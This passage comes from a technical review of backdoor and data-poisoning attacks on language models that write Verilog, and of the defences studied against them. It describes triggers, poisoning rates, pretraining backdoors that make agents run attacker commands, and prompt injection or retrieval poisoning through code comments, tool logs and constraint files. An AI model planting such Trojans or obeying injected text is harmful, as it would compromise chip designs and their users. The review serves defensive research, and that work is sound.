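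The cause of the drop is less certain, because *RTLGuard* compares the poisoned models with the originals rather than with models fine-tuned on 10,000 clean samples. Some of the loss could therefore come from the fine-tuning itself. However, the original Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 32.1% in *RTLGuard*, while Yang and colleagues' version scored 41.7% after fine-tuning on clean data. The experiments differ too much for an exact comparison, but fine-tuning on reasonable data evidently doesn't have to lower the score.

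It is also unclear whether these models had learned to insert Trojans only when a prompt contains a trigger. The description of the poisoned data covers rare conditions that activate the Trojan inside the circuit, but it doesn't specify any wording in the prompt that should make the model insert one. Because four-fifths of the examples contain Trojans, a model could learn that Verilog usually contains one. The ASR on prompts without a trigger would show whether this had happened, but *RTLGuard* doesn't report it.

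The two attacks may not be equally strong, even though the 91% is close to Yang and colleagues' 92% for the same base model, because the test prompts and definitions of success differed. The tasks also differed in difficulty. One attack used about 600 malicious pairs to teach the model a single fixed snippet, while the other used 8,000 to teach it a variety of Trojans that had to fit each design, which is harder.

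*SafeTune*, an earlier study by the group behind *RTLGuard*, reported the highest averages, 94% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 96% for CodeLlama-13B. Its test used 125 Trojan prompts across five kinds of design, including encryption circuits, memories and serial ports. The researchers made their Trojan data by using ChatGPT to expand 70 existing examples to 2,500, then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 samples.

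The training and test sets shared no samples, but samples in both could be variations on the same example, so the test may partly measure how well the models memorized a handful of Trojans. *SafeTune* doesn't give the share of its fine-tuning data that was malicious, so its results can't be compared with Yang and colleagues' by poisoning rate.

### How the researchers recognised a Trojan

Yang and colleagues used a program to search the generated code for the pattern of the planted register. This is a good method for a fixed snippet, because a model is very unlikely to write the same lines by accident. They acknowledge that the program would miss a Trojan written in another form, so the 89% applies only to that snippet. It also doesn't check whether the register would leak anything from a finished chip.

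Because the Trojans in *RTLGuard* are too varied for pattern matching, Rezakhani and colleagues gave each specification and the resulting code to a larger model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. It labelled the code clean or malicious and assigned each malicious case to one of the four types. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 100 prompts whose code the model labelled malicious.

An AI judge may mistake a bug for a Trojan, and the poisoned models made many ordinary mistakes, failing 70–82% of VerilogEval's problems. The judge also classified most of their malicious output as changes to the circuit's function, the type that most resembles a bug. Running the same judge on the original models' output would show how many false alarms to subtract, but *RTLGuard* doesn't report this comparison.

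Rezakhani and colleagues checked the judge in two other ways. After applying their defence to one model, they used DeepSeek-Coder, which is from another model family, as a second judge and got the same ASR of 12%, although two judges can agree on a total while flagging different designs. They also inspected designs by hand, including all those the judge still labelled malicious, and agreed with more than 90% of the labels. Because both checks covered a model after the defence was applied, they provide some support for the claim that few Trojans remained, but less for the 91% measured beforehand.

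The size of the test matters less, because a measured ASR of 91% on 100 prompts is compatible with a true rate between about 84% and 95%, and any rate in that range would be alarming. *RTLGuard* also used a second set of 100 prompts from another source, and for each of the four poisoned models it lists exactly the same ASR on the second set as on the first. Four exact matches would be a surprising coincidence, so the second set may not independently confirm the rates before treatment.

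### Whether frontier models are vulnerable

The models in these experiments are reasonable stand-ins for those researchers use. In *Large Language Model for Verilog Code Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) reviewed 102 papers and found that Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen were the most common open model families. But companies can also use frontier models, which are far larger and may write Verilog without specialised fine-tuning. An outsider trying to backdoor a frontier model would probably have to poison its pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which it first learns.

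*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a poisoning attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data. This matters for frontier models, whose training sets are so large that poisoning even 1% would be impossible. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of its training text.

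The same held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 samples to 100,000. GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, behaved similarly.

Yang and colleagues varied the poisoning rate in a dataset of fixed size, so the number of malicious pairs rose with the percentage, which makes the two effects impossible to separate. If the number matters more, a larger dataset offers little protection. PyraNet, one of the larger Verilog datasets, has 692,000 samples, so 250 poisoned ones would be 0.04% of it. But none of these studies tested a Verilog model at such a low rate, and a convincing Trojan is probably harder for a model to learn to produce than gibberish.

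A backdoor from pretraining must also survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant or agent. Souly and colleagues left open whether theirs would, though they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened one of them. Hu, Hu and colleagues tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026). They trained three small Qwen3 models from scratch with 0.1% of the text poisoned, then used only clean data to turn each into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program chosen by the attacker.

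The backdoor survived. When the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test prompts, and the 0.6-billion-parameter agent did so for 13.1%. A rare string of symbols worked much less well as a trigger, reaching 10.5% on the largest model. Counting any success in 32 attempts makes these rates look high compared with those in the Verilog studies, where each prompt got one answer.

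Hu and colleagues also ran the controls missing from the Verilog work, and their poisoned agents fully met the stealth condition. The clean models never produced the malicious command, with or without the trigger, and the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of samples when the trigger was absent. The poisoned models' scores on general benchmarks stayed within one percentage point of the clean models' scores.

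Neither pretraining study involved hardware, and a model with 4 or 13 billion parameters is small by current standards. Still, all the evidence on size shows larger models to be either easier to backdoor (Yang and colleagues; Hu and colleagues) or no harder (Souly and colleagues). That is a good reason not to assume that frontier models are safe because they are big. Their developers may filter the data better or notice a backdoor during testing, but these experiments didn't examine such precautions.

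### From benchmark problems to a whole chip

*ML For Hardware Design Interpretability* notes that many Verilog benchmarks contain no design longer than 2,048 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), while real designs can run to hundreds of thousands. *RTLGuard* limited each answer to 1,024 tokens.

A project's size could help or hinder the attacker. A large project produces many requests, so an ordinary word used as a trigger is likely to appear in one of them, and a few extra lines are easier to overlook among thousands. But the trigger may appear when the model is writing a module that handles nothing secret, such as one that blinks a light, and a register that copies that module's input is useless to the attacker. The model would also be working from long documents and existing code, and the Verilog experiments don't show whether one word still has the same effect among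 so much other text.

None of the four Verilog studies took a poisoned design past the generated code and through the rest of the design flow, which includes checks that a benchmark leaves out. For example, Yang and colleagues planted a register that nothing in the design reads, and many lint tools would warn about it. However, a large design can produce so many of these warnings that engineers stop reading them.

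## Suppressing or removing a backdoor in a Verilog model

A company that suspects its Verilog model has a backdoor can stop using it, but the replacement may also come from a supplier whose training data the company can't inspect. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a backdoored model safe to use. Some methods change the request before it reaches the model, or control how the model picks each word. Others retrain the model, or filter the data before training.

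### Rewriting the request

A trigger in the wording of a request has no effect if the model never receives it. Yang and colleagues tested three defences based on this idea on their nine backdoored models (three base models, each poisoned separately with three kinds of trigger). ONION, developed for ordinary text, uses the small language model GPT-2 to find the words that least fit their context, then deletes them. Back-translation uses GPT-5 to translate the request into Chinese and back. Paraphrasing asks GPT-5 to treat the request as unsafe and reword it. The table gives averages over the nine models.

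| Defence | ASR, VerilogEval | ASR, ResBench | Pass@1, VerilogEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 93% | 41% |
| ONION, five tokens deleted | 60% | 12% | 35% |
| Back-translation | 69% | 48% | 43% |
| Paraphrasing | 24% | 13% | 40% |

ONION worked much better on ResBench, where requests are shorter and an odd word stands out more. It would probably work less well on real specifications, which are usually far longer than benchmark problems. It also lowered pass@1, because some of the words it deleted were part of the specification.

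Paraphrasing had the best average result of the three on VerilogEval, but its effect varied widely between triggers. The ASR fell to about 12% for the meaningless token and 10% for the harmless-looking sentence, but only to 49% for the ordinary adjective. GPT-5 may replace an adjective with a near-synonym, and a backdoored model can respond to the synonym too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger set off the malicious behaviour in general-purpose models.

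In *SafeTune*, Rezakhani and colleagues had ChatGPT reword 125 test requests and change anything that resembled a trigger. The attack success rate fell from 94% to 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96% to 40% for CodeLlama-13B, although averaging the paper's figures for each kind of design gives 41% and 42%. The effect varied widely between designs. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the rate dropped to 12% for RSA encryption circuits but stayed at 80% for a small microcontroller.

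Rewriting the specification is the only defence here that works on a model behind an ordinary commercial service, because it needs no access to the model's internals. But a design house that runs its own model for confidentiality won't want to send each specification to GPT-5 for rewriting. A company willing to do so could have GPT-5 write the Verilog instead.

### Semantic Consensus Decoding

Yang and colleagues designed their own defence, Semantic Consensus Decoding, to remove a trigger without having to recognise it. The defence relies on the assumption that attackers will put triggers in the non-functional part of a request, as existing attacks mostly do. Non-functional requirements, such as efficient or tidy code, don't affect the testbench's expected results, whereas functional requirements, such as the width of a counter or the type of reset, do.

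The first step is to extract the functional requirements. A small model with 0.6 billion parameters shortens "Design an efficient 4-bit shift register with async reset" to "4-bit shift register with async reset". To create its training data, two experienced Verilog engineers labelled 100 specifications by hand, GPT-4o labelled thousands more from their examples, and GPT-5 removed the poor ones.

The suspect model then runs on both the full request and the reduced one. Before generating each token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. The two runs should produce similar logits unless the deleted words included a trigger, in which case the logits should differ sharply because only the full request contains it.

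The last step blends the logits from the full request, $\ell_{\text{full}}$, with those from the reduced one, $\ell_{\text{key}}$:

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{key}} + e^{-\beta D}\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{key}}), \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{i=1}^{V}(\ell_{\text{full},i} - \ell_{\text{key},i})^2}$$

Here *V* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, *D* is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets, and *β* determines how strongly the defence reacts to *D*. With the default *β* of 1.5, *D* = 0.1 gives the full request a weight of $e^{-0.15}$, or 0.86, so the model writes nearly what it would have written without the defence. *D* = 2 gives a weight of $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, so the output depends mostly on the reduced request. Yang and colleagues blend the two instead of always using the reduced request because harmless descriptions often help the model write better code.

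An earlier defence, *CleanGen* (2024), makes a similar comparison with a second model. When the suspect model gives a token a much higher probability than the reference model does, CleanGen replaces it with the token the reference model predicts. In tests reported in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), which didn't involve Verilog, CleanGen used a clean reference model trained for the same task and cut the attack success rate of three attacks on Llama 2 from 90% or more to zero. Semantic Consensus Decoding needs no second Verilog model, but both of its runs use the backdoored model, so it depends entirely on the extractor to remove the trigger.

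#### The claimed limit on attackers

Yang and colleagues also present a proof that no trigger in the non-functional part of a request can push the model far. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which the trigger raises the logit of a malicious token. They assume that *D* equals $\Delta$, so the push left after blending is

$$f(\Delta) = \Delta e^{-\beta\Delta}, \qquad f'(\Delta) = e^{-\beta\Delta}(1 - \beta\Delta)$$

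The derivative is zero at $\Delta = 1/\beta$, where the push reaches its maximum of $1/(\beta e)$. For $\beta = 1.5$ this is about 0.25, which would raise the odds of the malicious token by only 28%. Increasing $\Delta$ beyond $1/\beta$ with a stronger trigger would not help the attacker, because the weight would shrink faster than $\Delta$ grew.

The calculus is correct, but the assumption that *D* equals $\Delta$ is not safe. *D* is an average over the whole vocabulary, and a trigger might change the logits of only a few tokens. If it changes *m* of them by $\Delta$ each and leaves the others alone, then

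$$D = \Delta\sqrt{\frac{m}{V}} \quad \text{and the maximum push is} \quad \frac{1}{\beta e}\sqrt{\frac{V}{m}}$$

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, about the size of CodeLlama's, a trigger that raises one logit by 10 gives a *D* of only 0.056. The full request keeps a weight of 0.92, and the remaining push is 9.2, or 37 times the supposed maximum. This case is extreme, since a real trigger probably changes many logits at once, but it shows that the bound isn't a guarantee.

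The paper's measurements also contradict the bound. At *β* = 0.5, the bound would allow a push of 0.74, which roughly doubles the odds of the malicious token. A backdoored model should almost never write the Trojan without the trigger, so those odds should still be very small after doubling. But CodeLlama's ASR on VerilogEval at that setting was 88%, barely below the 89% without a defence.

#### Results on the two benchmarks

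The measured results don't depend on the proof. Yang and colleagues report that, with *β* at 1.5, the average attack success rate fell from about 89% to 2.16% on VerilogEval and from 93% to 1.39% on ResBench. The rate fell to zero in 11 of the 18 combinations of model, trigger and benchmark. The ordinary adjective used as a trigger, which survived paraphrasing about half the time, succeeded in at most 2.4% of cases.

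The ResBench average is probably a little too low. CodeLlama's ASR on that benchmark is 1.2% in the main results, but in the paper's separate test of *β* values it is 4.8% at *β* = 1.5 and 1.2% at 2.5, so the main figure seems to come from the stronger setting. Using the figure for 1.5 raises the overall average to about 2.6%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the defence does little harm to ordinary code, but they don't establish that it improves it. CodeLlama's reported pass@1 on VerilogEval was almost nine points higher with the defence than after clean fine-tuning. However, the defended percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 156. They fit totals of 132 problems for one trigger and 84 for each of the other two, so the scoring apparently left some problems out. If those were the harder ones, the improvement could be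 an artefact. For the other two models, whose figures do fit 156 problems, pass@1 rose by 0.2 and 3 points.

A company would also have to choose *β* without knowing the trigger, so it could not measure the ASR. The right value varies widely between models. A *β* of 0.5 cut DeepSeek-Coder's ASR to zero but barely changed CodeLlama's. Yang and colleagues picked 1.5 after seeing the results on these benchmarks. A cautious user could set it higher, since at 2.5 no model's average ASR exceeded 1.2% and pass@1 stayed within about two points of its value at 1.5.

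The defence kept the attack success rate on Qwen2.5-Coder below 5% when Yang and colleagues varied the share of malicious training data and the size of the model. The rate was 1.5% when 1% of the training data was malicious and 4.7% when 10% was. It was between about 3% and 4% for both the smallest version they tested, with 0.5 billion parameters, and the largest, with 14 billion.

Extraction takes 50–200 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card. Running the Verilog model a second time for every token adds more overhead than extraction and could double the computation. The second run needs more computation as the Verilog model grows, although Yang and colleagues say that the overhead stays constant because the extractor stays small.

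#### What gets through the extractor

Two engineers checked the extractor's output for 100 specifications. In 80 cases, the extractor kept all the functional requirements and removed everything else. It made minor mistakes in 17 and lost important information in three. Some phrases are hard to classify, such as "efficient implementation", which may be filler or a real limit on the circuit's size.

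As an extreme test, Yang and colleagues replaced the reduced request in the second run with only the module header, which gives the module's name, inputs and outputs. At the default setting, the ASR fell to zero, but pass@1 fell from 46% to 17%. The header often doesn't specify what to build, since an adder and a multiplier can have the same inputs and outputs.

Yang and colleagues concede that a trigger placed among the functional requirements may survive, because the extractor is meant to keep those. They doubt that attackers would put one there, partly because tampering with functional requirements could make the design fail its testbench. That reason is weak, since a design can meet every requirement and still contain a Trojan. They argue more convincingly that attackers can't control what victims ask for, so a trigger tied to an unusual requirement might never appear. The defence also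 passes the module header to both runs, so it wasn't built to stop triggers such as the module name in one of Mankali and colleagues' case studies.

### Retraining with a clean teacher

A defence that runs while the model generates code leaves the backdoor in place. *CROW* (2024), which proposes a way to repair the model itself, points out that the malicious behaviour can return if somebody switches such a defence off, and that the defence adds overhead to every request. CROW's retraining is done once and takes a few minutes.

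RTLGuard, the defence of Rezakhani and colleagues, applies this approach to Verilog. The company takes a small model that it trusts, fine-tunes it on trusted pairs of specifications and RTL, and then freezes it. This teacher guides the retraining of the suspect model, called the student. Both read the same trusted examples, and the training adjusts the student to reduce a weighted sum of three errors:

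$$\mathcal{L} = 1.0\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.9\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} + 0.03\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}}$$

The first term, cross-entropy, is the usual training error. It is large when the student gives a low probability to the next token of the trusted RTL:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\sum_{t} \log P_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The second term, knowledge distillation, compares the student's probabilities for every possible next token with the teacher's:

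$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KD}} = \frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{t} \text{KL}\!\left(\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_t^T}{\tau}\right) \Big\|\ \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{z_t^S}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the RTL, $z^T$ and $z^S$ are the teacher's and student's logits, and KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Dividing the logits by a "temperature" $\tau$ of 2 gives more weight to the teacher's less likely tokens. If there are only two possible tokens and their logits differ by 4, the teacher's probabilities are 98% and 2% at a temperature of 1, but 88% and 12% at a temperature of 2. The student then learns from the teacher's plausible alternatives as well as its most likely token.

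The third term, feature alignment, compares the numbers inside the two models just before they produce their outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t} \left\| h_t^S - W h_t^T \right\|^2$$

The matrix *W*, also learned during training, converts the teacher's activations $h^T$ to the dimension of the student's, $h^S$. This conversion allows a small teacher to guide a larger student from another model family.

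Training makes a single pass through the data and changes only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the student's original ones. Afterwards the company discards the teacher and runs the repaired model as usual.

#### How well the repair worked

The table shows some of the pairings on the first test set. "Original" means the public model before Rezakhani and colleagues poisoned it.

| Student | Teacher | ASR, before and after | Pass@1, original | Pass@1, poisoned | Pass@1, repaired |
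|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen 7B | 91% → 16% | 32% | 19% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen 1.5B | 91% → 32% | 32% | 19% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen 3B | 94% → 18% | 42% | 18% | 44% |
| Code Llama-13B | Qwen 3B | 93% → 18% | 36% | 21% | 40% |
| CodeV-R1 | Qwen 3B | 68% → 16% | 57% | 29% | 31% |
| CodeV-R1 | Qwen 1.5B | 68% → 20% | 57% | 29% | 21% |

With 100 test prompts, an ASR of 16% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 10–24%. The drop from 91% is far too large to be chance, but about one triggered request in six still produced code that the judge model labelled a Trojan. On the second set of 100 prompts, the ASR was 12%. The second judge model, DeepSeek-Coder, matched the 12% figure, so the cross-check doesn't appear to cover the 16%.

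The judge may also have mistaken some ordinary bugs for Trojans, so the true ASR could be lower than measured both before and after the repair. Some of the change may reflect this error, because the repaired Qwen2.5-Coder-7B makes far fewer mistakes than the poisoned one.

The repair can make a model worse at writing Verilog. CodeV-R1 was the best of the four models at this before poisoning, but neither teacher brought it close to its original score of 57%, and the smaller teacher left it worse than the poisoned version. CodeV-R1's developers trained it to reason before it writes code, and imitating a small model without that training may have damaged this skill.

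In the best result, the clean teacher and the suspect model both have 7 billion parameters. A company that already has such a teacher, fine-tuned on trusted Verilog, could use it and discard the suspect model. *RTLGuard* doesn't list the teachers' own pass@1 scores, so readers can't tell what the repaired student adds. The case for RTLGuard is stronger when the student is much larger than its teacher, as with the 14-billion-parameter model and its 3-billion-parameter teacher.

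#### What each part contributes

Rezakhani and colleagues also repaired Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with parts of the method missing. Fine-tuning on the trusted data without a teacher cut the ASR from 91% to 30% and raised pass@1 to 31%. Adding knowledge distillation brought the ASR to 19% and pass@1 to 40%, and adding feature alignment brought them to 16% and 46%. The difference between 19% and 16% on 100 prompts could easily be due to chance, so the evidence for feature alignment rests on pass@1. Using DoRA, a different type of adapter, gave the lowest ASR, 9%, but that gap could also be due to chance.

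Two older methods lowered the ASR nearly as much as RTLGuard. Neural Attention Distillation, which also uses a teacher, had an ASR of 24% and a pass@1 of 44%. Selective Amnesia, which makes a model forget and then retrains it on clean data, had an ASR of 22% but a pass@1 of only 29%. RTLGuard was clearly better than Selective Amnesia at preserving the model's ability to write Verilog, but its lead over Neural Attention Distillation is too small to be sure of.

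The hardest test for this approach would be a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary requests. The trusted examples don't contain the trigger, so such a backdoor causes no error on them, and training on them doesn't directly act against it. The backdoor may still weaken as other weights change, but Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened one of their backdoors only slowly, and the backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* survived clean training.

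RTLGuard hasn't clearly been tested on a backdoor that leaves a model's ordinary performance intact. Trojans made up 80% of the poisoned training data, and the models became visibly worse at ordinary problems, so the trusted examples may have been correcting a general tendency to write bad Verilog. Testing RTLGuard on one of Yang and colleagues' models would be more informative, because those models learned one Trojan from 5% of their data and kept their benchmark scores.

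RTLGuard also needs a good deal of trusted data. Its developers describe the set as small, but they used 5,000 pairs.

### Filtering the data before training

A company that does its own fine-tuning can try to remove the malicious examples first. *SafeTune* does this with two filters. One converts each request into numbers that represent its meaning, estimates how suspicious the request is, and keeps the least suspicious of several paraphrases. The other turns the RTL into a graph of how data moves between signals and rejects designs whose graphs resemble a Trojan's. Neither filter needs a testbench or a clean copy of the design, but Rezakhani and colleagues had to train the second one to recognise Trojans, using part of a collection of clean and Trojan designs.

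The filters alone barely reduced the ASR, from 94% to 91% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and from 96% to 94% for CodeLlama-13B, a difference of about three prompts out of 125. Combining the filters with the paraphrasing described earlier gave 33% and 37%, compared with 37% and 40% for paraphrasing alone. Rezakhani and colleagues conclude that the two defences complement each other, but differences this small could be due to chance. For RSA circuits, adding the filters raised Qwen2.5-Coder's ASR from 12% to 28%.

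*SafeTune* doesn't report how many malicious examples the filters caught, so the cause of the failure is unclear. The filters may have missed most of the examples, or they may have caught nearly all of them and still left enough to teach the backdoor. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean data surrounded them. In that second case, a filter would have to be close to perfect to make much difference.

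The filters at least did little harm. Pass@1 on VerilogEval stayed at 37.1% for Qwen2.5-Coder and fell from 32.6% to 32.0% for CodeLlama. A stricter filter might do more harm, especially when Verilog training data is already scarce. Knechtel and colleagues report that strict thresholds for filters that remove memorised benchmark problems made models worse at writing valid code.

### Unlearning known malicious examples

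If the company discovers the malicious examples after training, it could delete them and fine-tune a clean copy of the base model on the remaining data. This removes their influence completely and is practical for a model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples. Machine unlearning is meant for cases where retraining would take too much compute or the clean copy isn't available. It changes the existing model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data.

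Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *SALAD*, compared six unlearning methods on Verilog models. Each method needs a "forget set" of the data to remove, and most also use a "retain set" of the data to keep. The basic goal is to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$$

Training normally reduces a model's error on every example. Here the minus sign makes training increase the error on the forget set, and *λ* controls how strongly. Gradient ascent, the crudest method, increases this error without protecting the model's performance on other examples. SimNPO is gentler because it weakens the effect on an example once the model has become unlikely to reproduce it.

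For the test on malicious code, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on a clean dataset plus 835 poisoned designs based on Mankali and colleagues' attack. They then used the same 835 designs as the forget set. A real defender would first have to find the poisoned designs, which is the hard part.

Wang and colleagues measured forgetting by how much of each poisoned design the model still reproduced in the same order. The score was 94% before unlearning and under 3% after gradient ascent, which they describe as optimal for erasing malicious code. But a model that had never seen the poisoned designs scored 74%, because most of a poisoned design is ordinary Verilog that any model might write. A score of 3% suggests that the model has also forgotten how to write the legitimate circuit. SimNPO scored 72% after one pass, much closer to the clean model, and they choose it in their final comparison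 for this reason.

This measure can't show whether the backdoor is gone. A Trojan may be only a few lines of code, so a model could score 72% whether or not it still produces them. *SALAD* reports no attack success rate after unlearning. Knechtel and colleagues, whose lead author also worked on *SALAD*, write that methods like SimNPO can surgically remove backdoors while preserving coding ability, a stronger claim than these results support.

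The damage to coding ability is easier to see. Wang and colleagues measured it on models made to forget a set of benchmark problems, not malicious code. A clean model had a pass@1 of 38% on VerilogEval. For the models made to forget, pass@1 was zero after three passes of gradient ascent, 32% after SimNPO and 35% after RMU, which scrambles the model's internal response to the problems it is meant to forget.

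*When Forgetting Builds Reliability* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces much of this damage to the keywords and punctuation that all Verilog designs share. A model trained to avoid everything in the forget set also learns to avoid words such as "module" and "assign". The paper's method leaves such words out of the forgetting error and stops unlearning an example once the model has forgotten it well enough. When CodeLlama-7B had to forget 30% of its fine-tuning data, its pass@1 on held-out problems fell from 49% to 3% with gradient ascent and to 1% with SimNPO, but only to 44% with the new method. Llama-3-8B lost more than half of its score even with the new method. Liang and colleagues chose the data to forget at random and didn't test the method on a backdoor.

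Even with a complete forget set, gradient ascent can redirect a trigger instead of disabling it. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi, 2026) explains how this happens in a model that sorts text into categories. Lowering the score of the attacker's chosen category automatically raises the others, so the trigger may then send the text to a different wrong category. If the same happened in a Verilog model, the model might stop writing the known Trojan and start writing other faulty code, and a test that searches only for the known Trojan would record a success.

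Chapagain and colleagues instead train a model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. If *p* is the model's set of probabilities for a clean request and *q* the set for the same request with the trigger added, the training reduces

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) + \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

along with the difference between the model's internal numbers in the two cases. This builds into the weights what Semantic Consensus Decoding tries to achieve on each request. It requires knowing the trigger or reconstructing it, and the tests so far cover text classification only. There is also a more general reason for doubt. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) cites earlier work in which the best unlearning methods of the time failed to remove poisoning from deep learning models.

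### Access, cost and remaining risk

The ASR column gives results on Verilog models. The attacks and the ways of recognising a Trojan vary, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Defence | What the defender needs | Cost | ASR with the defence | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing (Yang and colleagues; *SafeTune*) | Only the requests | An extra model call per request, and possibly confidentiality | 13–40% on average | The new wording may still act as a trigger |
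| Semantic Consensus Decoding (Yang and colleagues) | The model's logits for every token | Up to twice the computation on every request | 2–3% | Triggers in functional requirements or the module header |
| RTLGuard (Rezakhani and colleagues) | The model's files, a trusted teacher and 5,000 trusted pairs in the tests | One round of retraining, and lost skill in some models | 12–32%, depending on the teacher and test set | Backdoors that stay silent on ordinary requests |
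| Data filtering (*SafeTune*) | The whole training set, and labelled Trojans to train a filter | Extra work before training | 91–94% | A few malicious examples may be enough |
| Unlearning (*SALAD*) | The model's files and the malicious examples | Retraining, with a severe loss of skill under some methods | Not measured | The trigger may still work |

For a company that runs its own model, Semantic Consensus Decoding has the best evidence and needs the least preparation. It could also protect a model already repaired with RTLGuard, since it works on requests and RTLGuard works on weights, but neither paper tests the combination.

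Even when the ASR is low, the risk of a Trojan grows with the number of requests that contain the trigger. If each such request has a chance *p* of producing a Trojan, and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one Trojan in *n* requests is $1 - (1 - p)^n$. For ten requests, that is about 20% at an ASR of 2.16% and 83% at 16%. The attacker needs only one of those circuits to reach the finished chip, so the company still has to check the Verilog that a defended model writes.

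## Malicious content in what a design agent reads

Even a model with no backdoor can write harmful Verilog if an attacker tampers with what it reads. A design agent reads a lot of text that its user didn't write, and all of it goes into the same input as the user's request. An attacker who controls some of that text needs no access to the model or its training data.

### Why a model may follow text it was only meant to read

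A Verilog compiler discards comments, so a comment can't change the circuit. A language model reads comments along with everything else. Let *s* be the agent's standing instructions, *u* the user's request, and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ the documents, code and tool output the agent has read so far. The software joins them into one long sequence, from which the model calculates the probability of each next token $y_t$:

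$$P(y_t \mid s, u, d_1, \dots, d_k, y_{<t})$$

This calculation does not force the model to treat *s* and *u* as commands and the rest only as information. Developers put markers between the parts and train models to prioritise the standing instructions, but this learned behaviour sometimes fails. Knechtel and colleagues therefore call the problem a fundamental weakness in agents' architecture.

Prompt injection means placing text in a model's input that gets the model to follow an attacker's instructions. Retrieval poisoning means adding harmful material to the library that an AI tool searches for examples or advice. A poisoned example may contain only flawed code for the model to imitate, with no instructions. Unlike poisoned training data, neither attack changes the model's weights, so deleting the bad document protects future designs, but not those the agent has already written.

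Prompt injection works on software agents in practice. SecurityWeek reports that researchers hijacked coding agents from three vendors through comments and titles posted on GitHub projects. One of the agents was a security review tool.

### What a design agent reads

*Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys 115 research systems. In 63 of them, the agent starts from a specification or other human-written text. Of those 63, ten also retrieve documents or past examples, and 28 run in an explicit loop, in which the agent revises its work using feedback such as compiler or simulator output. The table lists the main kinds of material an agent reads and what could go wrong with each.

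| Material | Who can influence it | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit blocks | The supplier | The agent copies a flaw or follows text in the block |
| Code comments | Anyone who can edit the code | The agent misjudges what the code does, or obeys the comment |
| Manuals and online advice | The tool vendor, or anyone who can post publicly | The agent picks a setting that weakens a check |
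| Retrieved examples | Anyone whose code gets into the library | The agent imitates a flaw |
| Tool logs | The tool, and whoever wrote the design it is running | The agent "repairs" the wrong thing |
| Scripts, constraints and rule files | Engineers, contractors, the factory, other agents | A check skips part of the design |

A tool log can contain malicious text even though a conventional program produces it, because some of the text comes from whoever wrote the circuit. A simulator prints messages contained in the design's code, and compiler warnings repeat the names of the design's signals.

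Constraint files can do damage without misleading the agent. Static timing analysis tools read a file that lists "false paths", which the tools should ignore because their delay doesn't matter. Listing a path whose delay does matter removes it from the check. Liu and colleagues describe LLM4SDC, which writes these files with almost perfect syntax but an accuracy of only 0.67 on false paths. With so many errors, an engineer who found a malicious entry could easily mistake it for one of the system's own.

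### How retrieval helps a model write Verilog

*DeepV* (Ibnat, Calzada and colleagues, 2025) presents a retrieval system that works with any language model with a large enough input. The system's library is VerilogDB, the collection described earlier, which is drawn partly from GitHub. It holds 20,392 modules selected from more than 30 gigabytes of raw code.

For each module, the system prepares a document containing the module's name, a plain-language description, its inputs and outputs, and the original comments, followed by the code. An embedding model converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an engineer asks for, say, a four-bit counter, the system converts the request in the same way, finds the documents with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the request. The language model then writes the counter with several existing counters in its prompt.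 Retrieval improved GPT-5's performance on VerilogEval by nearly 17%.

Ibnat and colleagues call the examples high-quality and validated. They validated each module by compiling it with Icarus Verilog, an open-source compiler, and synthesising it with Yosys. These checks remove broken code but not deliberate flaws. The search matches a request largely against each module's description and comments, so it would return a counter with a hidden flaw and an accurate-looking description as readily as a sound one. The model would also receive the flawed counter's comments.

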